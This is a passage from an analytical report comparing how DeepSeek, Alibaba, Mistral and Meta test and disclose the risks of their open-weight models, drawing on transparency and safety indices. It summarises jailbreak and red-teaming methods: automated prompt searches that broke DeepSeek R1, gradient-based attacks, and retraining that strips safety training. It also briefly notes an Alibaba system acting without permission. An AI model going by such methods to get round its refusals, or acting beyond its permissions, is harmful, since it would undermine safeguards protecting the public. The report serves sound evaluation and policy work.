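The committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal, policy, product and other teams. DeepSeek may invite outside experts, but the accounts of the policy don't mention an outside body with power to block a release. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the people who evaluate a model must be organisationally independent of those who manage its release. This would separate the roles more than Meta does, where the head of the unit that builds the models can also approve their release.

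One weakness of the tiers is that they are relative. Concordia AI's findings would probably place V4-Pro-0813 in L1 for every kind of risk, so it would avoid the red-line analysis. That seems fine while the best open-weight model is fairly safe. But if another company released something dangerous, DeepSeek could release a slightly weaker model under the standard procedure. Meta changed its definition of "net new" in April 2026 to avoid a similar problem. According to Cheng's detailed Chinese account of the policy, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), DeepSeek will record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. This could catch some of these cases, depending on how much weight the committee gives it.

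DeepSeek must also test every open-weight candidate without guardrails. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that this means without the hosted service's safeguards. The requirement is sensible, but the test is weaker than the one Meta's framework requires for open weights. Removing the hosted service's safeguards leaves the model's trained refusals in place, and the published accounts don't mention any requirement to train those refusals away or to teach the model more about dangerous subjects.

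The most important change for readers outside the company concerns model cards, which DeepSeek promises to publish with every general-purpose release. Cheng reports that each card must state which risks the company evaluated, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and explain the release decision. A card that met these requirements would be closer to a safety report than anything DeepSeek had issued with a model before.

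But a summary can be very short, and the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. ChinaTechNews also points out that DeepSeek does not commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for the most capable models. Under the current policy, DeepSeek would have to write this analysis but could keep it private. It would be the most valuable document for a panel, because it would explain why the company thought a frontier model was safe to release openly.

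### Why has DeepSeek published so little?

DeepSeek gives no public explanation in any of these accounts, so the reasons offered are other people's opinions or conjecture. The experts cited by DIGITIMES think Chinese companies keep quiet about risk because the authorities are alert to threats from AI and bad news could damage market confidence. One of them, Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, says American companies publish risk assessments partly to raise money. The experts' explanation for Chinese companies' silence is the best supported, but it concerns those companies in general.

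Domestic rules may also influence what DeepSeek publishes. Chinese developers are required to make filings with their government, and DeepSeek might see the regulator as the proper audience for safety evidence. Its published documents neither confirm nor contradict this.

Political risk is another plausible reason. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea among the governments that restricted DeepSeek's app on official devices, and notes that NASA and the US Navy told staff not to use it. These restrictions arose from worries about data and national security. A published finding that the model could help someone grow a pathogen would have given critics another argument. But DeepSeek accepted some of this risk in 2026 when it commissioned an assessment it could not veto.

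DeepSeek's customers don't seem to have demanded more. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that V4.1 Flash-1017 was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the week after its October release. Its users evidently didn't wait for a safety report under the new policy, which came out seven weeks later. The article covers the hosted version and does not mention whether the weights are public.

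A shortage of staff is a less convincing explanation. It could explain the absence of expensive studies with human volunteers, and a small company may well have put almost everyone on training. The R1 paper's description of its core authors' work mentions coding, mathematics and infrastructure but not safety. But DeepSeek had enough staff to run multilingual safety tests once the paper went through peer review, and adding a paragraph of results to the V4 card would have taken very little work.

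What a panel could gain from confidential disclosure depends on why DeepSeek hasn't published more safety results. If DeepSeek has been protecting its reputation, it may have useful results that it would share privately if the panel firmly promised not to publish them. If it ran few tests before 2026, it would have little to hand over, and the panel would do better to ask it to run new tests before its next release.

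## What do Alibaba and Mistral publish about their models' risks?

Alibaba has published detailed results for a tool that detects harmful text, but much less about how its own models could help someone cause harm. Mistral has published some safety results for its newest flagship open-weight model, mainly about hacking. By June 2026 neither company had published a frontier safety framework, although Mistral had promised two years earlier to publish one.

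### Which Qwen flagships are open?

Most of Alibaba's models, which are called Qwen, are open-weight, but the largest usually have not been. Anyone can download the 235-billion-parameter flagship of the spring 2025 Qwen3 series, but Alibaba kept the weights of the larger Qwen3-Max closed. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, notes that one of the first two models in the next series was open-weight and the other proprietary. Alibaba offers the open one, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, both as a download and as a paid service.

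Alibaba changed course with Qwen3.8-Max in the summer of 2026 and made the weights available under a custom licence. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model ranked second among open models on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and that Alibaba had not yet published a technical report or model card for it. In August 2026, readers who wanted to know about the model's risks therefore had to rely on release notes, which emphasised training for agentic work (tasks in which a model acts through tools).

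### The Qwen3 technical report

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) is mostly about performance. Alibaba lists 15 benchmarks for the base models, which have only learned to continue text, and five groups of benchmarks for the finished models. None of the named benchmarks mainly tests refusals, bias or dangerous capabilities. One group is headed "alignment", which safety researchers use to mean that a model pursues the goals its developers intended. Here it covers following instructions, writing well and giving answers that people prefer. The open flagship scored 95.6 on one of these tests, Arena-Hard, just behind the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro at 96.4, but a model could get that score and still explain how to culture a pathogen.

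Alibaba's description of the training is similar. In the final stage, the company rewarded the models on more than 20 kinds of task, grouped under five abilities such as using tools and following a requested format. Refusing harmful requests is not one of the five, though training on human preferences may well have taught the models some refusals.

In its account of the training data, Alibaba says it labelled over 30 trillion tokens for traits such as educational value, subject and safety, and used the labels to filter and mix the data. Such filtering could matter a lot for biological risk, because a model that never saw the dangerous material is harder to misuse. But Alibaba does not explain what it counted as unsafe or how much it removed. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* also gives the company no credit for disclosing how it acquired the data.

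Alibaba may have run dangerous-capability evaluations and kept the results private. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, credits Alibaba with being more open than its peers about misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to act against its developers' or users' intentions. The index's summary gives no figures, so it is hard to know how much weight to give this finding.

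### What Qwen3Guard does

In September 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a set of open-weight classifiers that label text as safe, controversial or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes two versions. One labels a complete request or answer. The other checks an answer token by token as a model generates it, so that a company hosting the model can stop the answer partway through. About 86% of the time, the token-by-token version raised its first alarm in the sentence that people had marked as the first harmful one.

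The classifiers check for eight kinds of harm, including violence, non-violent crime, self-harm and the disclosure of personal information, and for attempts to jailbreak a model. Instructions for making weapons fall under violence, and hacking falls under non-violent crime. Biological weapons have no category of their own.

The "controversial" label is the most original part. Alibaba split its training examples into two halves, trained a strict classifier and a lenient one on each half, and applied both to the other half. It labelled an example controversial when the two classifiers disagreed. Users can decide whether to treat such cases as safe or unsafe. This makes sense because a children's app and a crime-fiction tool need different rules.

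Alibaba's headline results slightly overstate how well its Qwen3Guard classifier performs. The largest model averaged 90.0 on seven English tests of detecting harmful requests, against 87.0 for the best rival. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. But for each test, Alibaba used the better score from the strict and lenient settings. If either setting is used for all seven tests, the average falls to about 86, slightly below the rival's. On tests of detecting harmful answers, Qwen3Guard stays ahead with either setting.

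Qwen3Guard's scores measure how well it recognises harmful text, whoever or whatever wrote it. They don't measure whether the text would work, or whether a Qwen model can write something that a novice could not find elsewhere, so even a perfect score would not amount to a risk assessment. In the invented example, a filter might catch all 200 biology questions while the helpful-only model behind it could still answer 150 of them. The filter would help a company running Qwen as a service, but an attacker who had downloaded Qwen would not install it.

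Alibaba needed examples of unsafe answers to train the classifiers, but found that its safety-trained models rarely produced them. So it got them from models without that training, such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base, whose weights are public. Anyone else can get unsafe answers the same way, because an open base model, like DeepSeek's R1-Zero, is fairly close to a helpful-only model.

### A safety result inside the Qwen3Guard report

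The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes one useful test of a Qwen model. To find out whether its Qwen3Guard classifier could help train a safer model, Alibaba first tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that was already public. The test set, WildJailbreak, has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. A large Qwen3 model and WildGuard, a classifier from outside Alibaba, judged the answers.

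Alibaba then retrained Qwen3-4B in two ways. One version earned a reward whenever Qwen3Guard considered both its reasoning and its answer safe. For the other, a separate program scored how helpful each answer was, but an unsafe answer could earn at most −10 and a refusal at most −5. These are the results when the models answered without extended reasoning:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Safe answers (Qwen3 as judge) | Safe answers (WildGuard as judge) | Refusals |
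|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Rewarded for safety only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Rewarded for safety and helpfulness | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

By the stricter judge's count, more than half of the original model's answers were not safe, and it did slightly worse with extended reasoning switched on. The company was frank to publish this about its own model, even if it did so to show how much the new training helped. The result came several months after the Qwen3 report, and it covers a small model, so it is a poor guide to the flagship.

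The experiment also shows how much a safety score depends on the method of measurement. The two judges disagreed by 17 percentage points about the same answers from the original model. The version trained for both goals became much safer while refusing less often, presumably because it learned to give harmless answers to harmful prompts. A refusal rate, the figure Mistral published for its newest flagship, can therefore be a misleading measure of safety.

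### Mistral's missing framework

Mistral agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Mistral and Meta, but not Alibaba, among the original signatories. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks. According to the law firm Freshfields, each framework would state the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Details of the thresholds were due before a summit in France in early 2025.

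Mistral missed that deadline. In December 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, still listed it among the companies without a framework in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until 3 June 2026, urged Mistral and Alibaba to publish a framework. Five companies answered the institute's survey, which included questions about outside testing before release, but Mistral and Alibaba did not.

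Mistral's missing framework matters more than a missing test score. Meta's framework has several weaknesses, but readers can compare its thresholds with Meta's results and argue about the decision to release the model. Without thresholds from Mistral, they can't tell whether a result was reassuring, borderline or bad enough that the company should have withheld the weights. Alibaba's readers have the same problem, but Alibaba isn't on METR's list, so it doesn't seem to have broken this particular promise.

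Mistral has made a more specific commitment on child sexual abuse. In *Child abuse prevention*, it pledges to build preventive principles into how it develops, deploys and maintains its models. This approach is sensible and gives the developer some of the responsibility from the start.

### Model cards before Large 4

Mistral released Large 3, an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters, on 2 December 2025. Its model card describes the architecture, the hardware required and suitable uses, such as office assistants and scientific tasks. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are, describes the card as mainly a guide to running the model, but the index entry links to a different company's card, so this assessment deserves little weight. Mistral's legal site classes Large 3 as a general-purpose AI model and offers a separate archive of documentation, which is also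 worth checking.

Mistral's Medium 3, from 2025, is closed, although business customers can arrange to host it themselves. NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3 Overview* promotes the model's low cost and its coding and reasoning abilities. NVIDIA did not build the model and refers readers elsewhere for Mistral's own model card, so its page is not evidence of what Mistral tested.

Its successor, Medium 3.5, is open-weight, and its card comes closest to a general statement about responsibility. According to ConductAtlas, a website that analyses companies' terms, the card makes organisations that deploy the model primarily responsible for safety measures suited to their use, because the weights are open. This is a paraphrase, and Mistral's wording may be more careful.

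### Large 4: tests before the weights came out

Mistral disclosed more about Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters. On 6 October 2026 it opened a preview through an API and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Mistral wrote that cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities were meanwhile red-teaming the model (deliberately attacking or misusing it to find weaknesses). Their version had "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities".

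This was a good way to test an open-weight model, because the testers' version was closer to what an attacker could eventually make from the weights. The testers also started before the weights were public, while DeepSeek's outside assessors published their findings only long afterwards.

But Mistral announced the release date while the red-teaming was still under way and attached no condition to the date. Perhaps it would have postponed the release if the testers had found something alarming, but that would be easier to believe if it had published a threshold for doing so.

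The model also changed during those weeks. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that three weeks of extra training raised its coding and cyber defence scores before Mistral released the weights on 29 October. Its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, rose from 28% to 41%. Findings from early October might therefore understate what the released model can do, unless the testers repeated their work on later versions.

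The main safety figure in Mistral's release post is the model's average refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious cyber requests from three public test sets: JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. The preview version refused about 95%. Among other open models Mistral tested, Kimi K3 refused 94% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 51%. These numbers can help a company choose a model for its staff, but they cover only cyber requests, not biology, and they describe the model before anyone has tampered with it.

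Mistral presents its cyber capability results as selling points, but they are also evidence about risk. The preview solved 93% of Cybench challenges. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 scored almost the same in July, and Meta concluded that it could not rule out a high cyber risk before safeguards. The two companies may have run the test differently, and Cybench is only one measure. Still, Mistral was about to publish its weights, so it had more reason than Meta to explain why such a score was acceptable.

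Outside companies also tested Large 4. The consultancy Booz Allen found that it detected flaws in source code about as reliably as other leading cyber models, at an attractive cost. Mistral quotes this finding under the heading "Built for the Defenders". It is independent evidence that the model is useful to defenders, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do with the model. Mistral's marketing also goes slightly further than its data. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's claim to lead in cyber defence, but in Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, Large 4 scores 51%, behind DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56%.

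### Should the deployer be responsible?

Mistral explains its position most fully in the preview post, which is written in the company's name. It argues that "provider-level refusals can block legitimate vulnerability research and incident response", and that an organisation could lose access to a closed model during an attack. It says open weights let organisations do this work "under their own policies".

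Good evidence supports part of this. In one test, a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then patch it. Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, while the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused. Defenders often need to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and a security team knows its own work better than an AI company does. Mistral adds that attackers increasingly jailbreak the closed models, so the refusals may hold back defenders more than attackers.

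That last point also weakens Mistral's own safety case. If attackers can get around the refusals of closed models, whose developers can watch for misuse and improve their defences, they can surely get around those of Large 4. Its 96.6% refusal rate would then offer little protection. Defensive and malicious requests are also hard to tell apart, since an attacker can ask for help reproducing a flaw in the same words as a defender.

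The larger difficulty is that the deployer may be the attacker. Making deployers responsible works for a bank or a hospital, which has lawyers and a reputation to lose, but it doesn't stop a criminal group that downloads the same model. Most honest deployers also lack the specialists and money to test for severe risks, and by the time they have the weights, anyone else can download them too. Deployers can reasonably answer for how they use a model, but only Mistral could decide whether to publish it, and the Seoul commitments were about that decision.

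The Future of Life Institute is harsher and writes that Mistral's leadership "consistently downplays" frontier risk and at times dismisses it. The institute's summary does not quote the leaders, and Mistral uses state authorities as red-teamers, which suggests that it takes at least cyber risk seriously.

### What a reader can find

The table covers the Qwen3 and Qwen3Guard reports for Alibaba and the two Large 4 posts for Mistral. All the models in it are open-weight.

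| | Alibaba | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenarios | Categories of harmful text | General remarks about attackers and defenders in cybersecurity |
| Tests run | Jailbreak prompts on Qwen3-4B | Refusals and hacking skill on Large 4; red-teaming before the weights came out |
| Results | Safety and refusal rates | Refusal rate and cyber scores |
| Outside testers | None named for Qwen3-4B; Alibaba ran public tests itself | Booz Allen, plus unnamed partners and state authorities |
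| Reasons for release | To help others reproduce and build on the work | To give customers control and keep security teams working |

Both companies are weakest in the last row, where they give reasons to want open models in general. Many researchers would agree with those reasons, but a release decision also needs a reason to think that the particular model is safe enough to publish, such as a test result below a threshold.

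An international scientific panel could ask Mistral for the date of its last test and for the records it presumably has of what its red-teamers achieved with the less restricted version of Large 4. The panel would first have to ask Alibaba whether anyone tested Qwen3.8-Max for dangerous capabilities before its release. Regulators may already know some of the answers, because Mistral has confidential disclosure duties under the EU's code of practice and Alibaba has its own under Chinese rules.

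## How do the four compare on the same measures?

Two indices have scored all four companies, and all four did poorly on both. The Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 counts how many facts a company discloses about its main model, and none of the four scored above 32 out of 100. The AI Safety Index of July 2026 grades safety practices, and Meta got a D+, Alibaba a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The detailed findings are more useful than the rankings because each index compared some companies' open models with other companies' closed ones.

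### How the transparency index works

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Each of its 100 indicators is worth one point, which a company earns only if it discloses enough to answer a specific question. Of these indicators, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks; and 36 cover what happens after release.

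The researchers asked 23 companies to submit a report on their own disclosures, and seven did, including Meta. The researchers also searched for public documents from six important companies that did not submit a report, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, with help from an AI agent, and scored those companies on what they found. Two people marked each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then challenge their marks or supply more information, which raised scores by about ten points on average.

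Ten of the indicators bear most directly on safety evidence. Five are about risks. They ask whether the developer:

- lists the risks it considered
- tests for them before release and publishes the results on release
- provides the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests
- names outsiders who evaluated the model before deployment
- names the parties it contracted to evaluate risks

The other five measures are about mitigations. They cover whether the developer lists the safeguards it added in training, matches them to risks, publishes evidence that they work, lets others reproduce that evidence, and describes how it protects the weights from theft.

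The four companies earned 4 of a possible 40 points on these indicators. The paper does not print every score, but its totals show which indicators earned the points. Meta and DeepSeek each earned one for listing risks, and DeepSeek earned another for listing safeguards. Mistral earned its only point for describing how it prevents theft of its weights, which is worth disclosing for a closed model but irrelevant to the models whose weights Mistral releases.

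None of the four earned the point for publishing risk tests on release. Only four of the 13 companies did, although 12 published tests of their models' capabilities. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could invite lawsuits.

### How the safety index works

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Its staff compiled the evidence and sent each company a survey to fill gaps in the public record. Meta was the only one of the four to answer the survey.

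Seven outside experts then read the sheets and gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged those results.

This method relies more on judgement than the transparency index does, so experts can give more credit for a thorough biological test than for a superficial one. But the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts broadly agreed on a D+ or split between a B and an F.

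The sheets on risk assessment, which are more informative than the grades, are almost empty for DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3. The institute found no published evaluation of biological, chemical or cyber risk, of the model's ability to do AI research by itself, or of misalignment or manipulation. It also found no account of elicitation, no trial with human volunteers and no bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws). The entry for outside testing before release is "No public mention" for all three models, so some may have taken place in private.

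Meta's column is much fuller. It lists evaluations of Muse Spark in all these areas except manipulation, and eight outside organisations under testing before release. This somewhat overstates the outside testing, since several of the eight mainly supported Meta's own tests. According to the sheet, Meta did not specify whether its testers were financially independent.

The institute found no independent review of any of the nine companies' own safety evaluations, and no uplift trial on any of the models it graded.

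### The results side by side

| | Meta | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transparency index, December 2025** | | | | |
| Model scored | Llama 4 (open-weight) | R1 (open-weight) | Qwen3 (open-weight) | Medium 3 (closed) |
| Total out of 100 | 31 | 32 | 26 | 18 |
| Total in 2024 | 60 | Not scored | Not scored | 55 |
| Risk indicators, out of 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mitigation indicators, out of 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
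| **Safety index, July 2026** | | | | |
| Model graded | Muse Spark (closed) | V4 (open-weight) | Qwen 3.5 Max (closed) | Large 3 (open-weight) |
| Overall grade | D+ | F | D- | F |
| Risk assessment | D+ | F | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | C- | F | D- | F |
| Published tests for biological, cyber, autonomy and misalignment risks | Yes | None found | None found | None found |
| Outside testing before release | Yes | No public mention | No public mention | No public mention |
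| Answered the survey | Yes | No | No | No |

(One passage of the transparency paper gives Meta's total as 28, but its year-on-year comparison gives 31, which matches the 29-point fall on the index's website.)

DeepSeek ranks first of the four on transparency and third on safety, partly because it earned many of its transparency points for engineering facts, which count for less in the safety index. It got four of the nine points for computing resources, while Meta got two and Alibaba got one. DeepSeek's transparency total of 32 could therefore mislead someone looking for evidence about weapons. Its safety grade has fallen since the previous edition of the index, when it was a D.

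Mistral ranked last of the four on both indices. It also ranked last of all nine companies on the safety index, where the highest grade was a C+.

### Are open developers more transparent?

Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that openness correlates with transparency but is not sufficient for it. The scores support the second claim better than the first. The five developers with open flagship models average 50 points, and the eight with closed ones average 35. But that lead comes entirely from IBM, with 95, and AI21 Labs, with 66. The other three open developers, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, average 30.

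IBM and AI21 Labs also sell mainly to businesses, as does Writer, which scored 72 with a closed model. Wan and colleagues point out that businesses that build on a model take on some of its risks and may ask harder questions before buying it. Selling to businesses probably explains the high scores better than openness does, though 13 companies are too few to separate the two effects with confidence.

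The open developers' lead is also largest on data and computing power. On the five risk indicators, the open developers average 2 points and the closed developers average 1.4, but the open average drops to 1.25 without IBM. The index therefore gives little reason to expect that a company will publish more about dangerous capabilities because it publishes its weights.

The researchers counted Mistral as a closed developer because they assessed each company's flagship as of May 2025, and Mistral's was the closed Medium 3. They acknowledge that some companies release other models differently. Moving Mistral's 18 points to the open group would cut the gap between the groups from 15 points to about 7. That wouldn't be quite fair either, since an open Mistral model would probably have scored higher. The three open models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned three of the four points for basic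 information about the model, while Medium 3 earned none.

### Did Meta and Mistral really become so much less transparent?

The change of model also makes Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 hard to interpret. In 2024 Mistral described an open model, Mistral 7B, in a report it wrote itself. In 2025 the researchers had to find the evidence themselves, and companies without their own report scored about half as much as the others. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two years. Mistral did disclose much less about its flagship, but its general behaviour changed less than the 37-point fall suggests.

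Meta's fall is better evidence of a real decline, because the company submitted a report in both years and its flagship was open in both. Some of the losses are easy to identify. In 2024 Meta could cite a technical report on Llama 2 that set out which kinds of behaviour it restricted, but it issued no technical report for Llama 4. However, the new indicators also affect Meta's total, so the exact size of the drop means little. DeepSeek's one-point lead over Meta means even less, since DeepSeek might well have led by more if it had written a report.

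### Problems with the safety grades

The safety index's choice of models creates a similar problem. The index graded Meta and Alibaba on closed models, and DeepSeek and Mistral on open-weight ones. Meta's D+ therefore reflects the long report on Muse Spark, which did not assess the release of the model's weights. Readers can learn little from the grade about what Meta published with Llama 4, the open model that people could download.

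Closing a model can also improve a company's record on this index. One indicator covers whether users can remove safeguards by further training. The sheets list the weights of Muse Spark and Qwen 3.5 Max as protected, and V4 and Large 3 as having no safeguards that resist tampering. This is a reasonable way to measure risk, but another indicator gives credit for weights that customers can run privately, so the final grade counts openness both for and against a company.

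The institute's summary includes praise for Alibaba's openness about misalignment, but the risk-assessment sheet records no misalignment evaluation. The praise comes from the section on current harms, which also mentions that an Alibaba system acted without permission and that the company responded properly. The experts may have been praising Alibaba for disclosing that incident. If so, the two entries are compatible, but reporting a problem after it happens is much less useful for a release decision than testing for it beforehand.

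Meta's entry contains a second mismatch. The summary praises the company's bug bounties for covering catastrophic risks, but the sheet describes a programme limited to privacy and security flaws. Meta's survey answers might explain the difference. In both cases, readers should trust the detailed sheets over the summary.

### Does the institute's campaigning matter?

The Future of Life Institute campaigns to change how companies behave, and it argues in its report that they must honour their promises to pause development. Some of its indicators reflect these views. Companies can gain credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and for answering the institute's own survey. A company could reasonably object to losing marks because it disagrees with a campaign group or didn't answer its survey.

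This objection partly holds for the overall grades. All four companies got an F for existential safety, although the institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address that area. The institute also chose the graders, one of whom runs an organisation that advocates AI regulation. But the statement and the survey are only two of ten indicators in one of the six areas. The failing grades for risk assessment depend mainly on blank entries, which DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral could have shown to be wrong by pointing to a published test.

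The transparency index has potential conflicts of interest too. Stanford CRFM and its parent institute have partnerships with Google and IBM, and IBM scored highest. Wan and colleagues disclose the partnerships and write that they did not affect the scoring. Their published indicators make that claim easier to check than a confidential letter grade would.

### What the indices miss

A company can earn a high score for disclosure without testing for the right things. IBM earned all five points for risks on its open-weight Granite 3.3 model. Wan and colleagues quote seven risk scores from IBM's report, for categories such as deception, violence and substance abuse, but none is specifically about biological weapons or cyberattacks. If Alibaba published similar scores for its next flagship model, it could gain a point without telling a scientific panel anything about the risks that most worry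 the panel.

A company that publishes little may still have a model that behaves fairly well. The safety index includes results from outside benchmarks, which don't depend on the company's own documents. On HELM Safety, a Stanford test of harmful and discriminatory answers, Alibaba scored 0.98 out of 1, the highest of the eight companies with results. DeepSeek scored 0.80 and Mistral 0.67, and Muse Spark had no result. The Alibaba model tested was a preview of Qwen3.6-Max, while the risk sheets cover Qwen 3.5 Max. The preview is apparently also closed.

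The same three models did very badly on a test of whether they refuse hazardous virology questions. Alibaba's model scored 99.5, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro and Mistral Large 3 both scored 100, the worst possible score. Alibaba's strong HELM score would therefore offer little reassurance about biological misuse.

Neither index covers private evidence. The institute admits that it often cannot distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation because Chinese companies may deal with the authorities instead of making public commitments. The summary helps the experts interpret a blank entry, but they still can't see what a company filed with the authorities.

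Both sets of results are also old for this industry. The latest edition on the transparency index's website, from December 2025, covers models from the first half of that year. The safety index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before DeepSeek's release policy, Concordia AI's assessment and the outside testing of Mistral's open-weight Large 4. A new edition would have more evidence on DeepSeek and Mistral, but perhaps not on Alibaba.

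## What can outsiders learn by testing the released weights?

Outsiders have found weaknesses in open-weight models that the developers had not published, and they did not need permission to look. Most of their tests measure how readily a model complies with requests or how well it performs as released. Far fewer measure what the model could do after hostile retraining, although downloadable weights make that test possible.

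### Testing without permission

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro. In DeepSeek's own results, the model performed roughly as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two closed American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The gap came from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score to rule out a faulty setup. DeepSeek may simply have reported the tests on which its model did well, as companies often do, and readers would have had trouble noticing this without the outside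 test.

DeepSeek had no say in whether CAISI published any of this. Outsiders who depend on a developer for access are in a weaker position. METR (2025) reviewed the methods of an OpenAI safety study under a non-disclosure agreement and had to send its write-up to the company for approval. OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference to an unpublished draft. METR removed it but says its conclusions did not change.

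Anyone who doubts CAISI's result can also download the same weights and repeat the public tests. A developer cannot change or withdraw copies that other people already have, as it could with a model it hosts.

### What weights add to a paid interface

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares the kinds of access an auditor can have. "Black-box" access means sending prompts and reading the answers, "white-box" access includes the weights, and "outside-the-box" access covers the developer's records.

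| Access | What a tester can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box (for example, a paid interface) | Run test questions and search for prompts that get around refusals | The model's internal activity |
| White-box (for example, downloaded weights) | All of the above, plus inspect internal activity, compute stronger attacks and retrain the model | Training data, training code and the developer's own findings |
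| Outside-the-box (for example, company documents) | Examine the data, methods and earlier test results | The model itself, unless the auditor has that access too |

The computed attacks use gradients, which measure how a small change inside the model or its input would alter the output. A tester with gradients can search systematically for a damaging input, while a tester with only a paid interface has to rely more on trial and error. Human-written and computed attacks also find different failures, because people tend to write in ordinary language, while some computed attacks look like gibberish that nobody would think to try.

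A model's internal activity can show whether the model has picked up information that its answers do not reveal. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to users' politics. The auditor can question the model and collect cases in which it seems to pander or not. With the weights, the auditor can also train a simple program to predict a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program fails, that is stronger evidence than the collected cases that the model does not pander. They caution that these methods are imperfect.

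Retraining matters most for release decisions. Safety training often hides an ability without removing it. In several studies that Casper and colleagues cite, retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training. Some companies allow limited retraining through a paid interface, but they decide what customers may train the model to do.

Black-box tests are still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that they are the minimum for an informative audit because they show how a system would behave in practice. Many outside tests of open-weight models are black-box tests, including the best-known early test of DeepSeek's R1.

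### DeepSeek's models in 2025

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025. Within days, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had randomly chosen 50 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public collection, and used a program to search for wordings that R1 would answer. They succeeded with all 50, at a cost of less than $50. The same method worked less often on two closed models, succeeding 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1 and 36% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*.

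Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety. That looks doubtful because Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 did almost as badly: attacks on it succeeded 96% of the time, according to Futurism. DeepSeek may have put little effort into teaching R1 to refuse. Cisco sells protection for AI systems and used the article to recommend outside guardrails, so it had a commercial interest in alarming results.

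A Chinese team reached similar conclusions with different questions. For *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models*, Ying, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English based on China's security requirements for generative AI. Averaged over the four categories they scored, R1 gave unsafe answers about 22% of the time in Chinese and 62% in English, so an evaluator who tested it only in Chinese would have badly underestimated the problem. The open-weight V3 had a smaller gap, with about 9% in Chinese and 13% in English. Under jailbreaks, both models gave unsafe answers to most requests.

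The team also tested two Alibaba models. The closed Qwen-Max gave unsafe answers 3.6% of the time, and the open-weight QwQ-32B did so 26.6% of the time. But QwQ-32B, like R1, is a reasoning model, and Ying and colleagues think that showing the reasoning gives attackers more to exploit, so the difference can't be attributed to openness alone.

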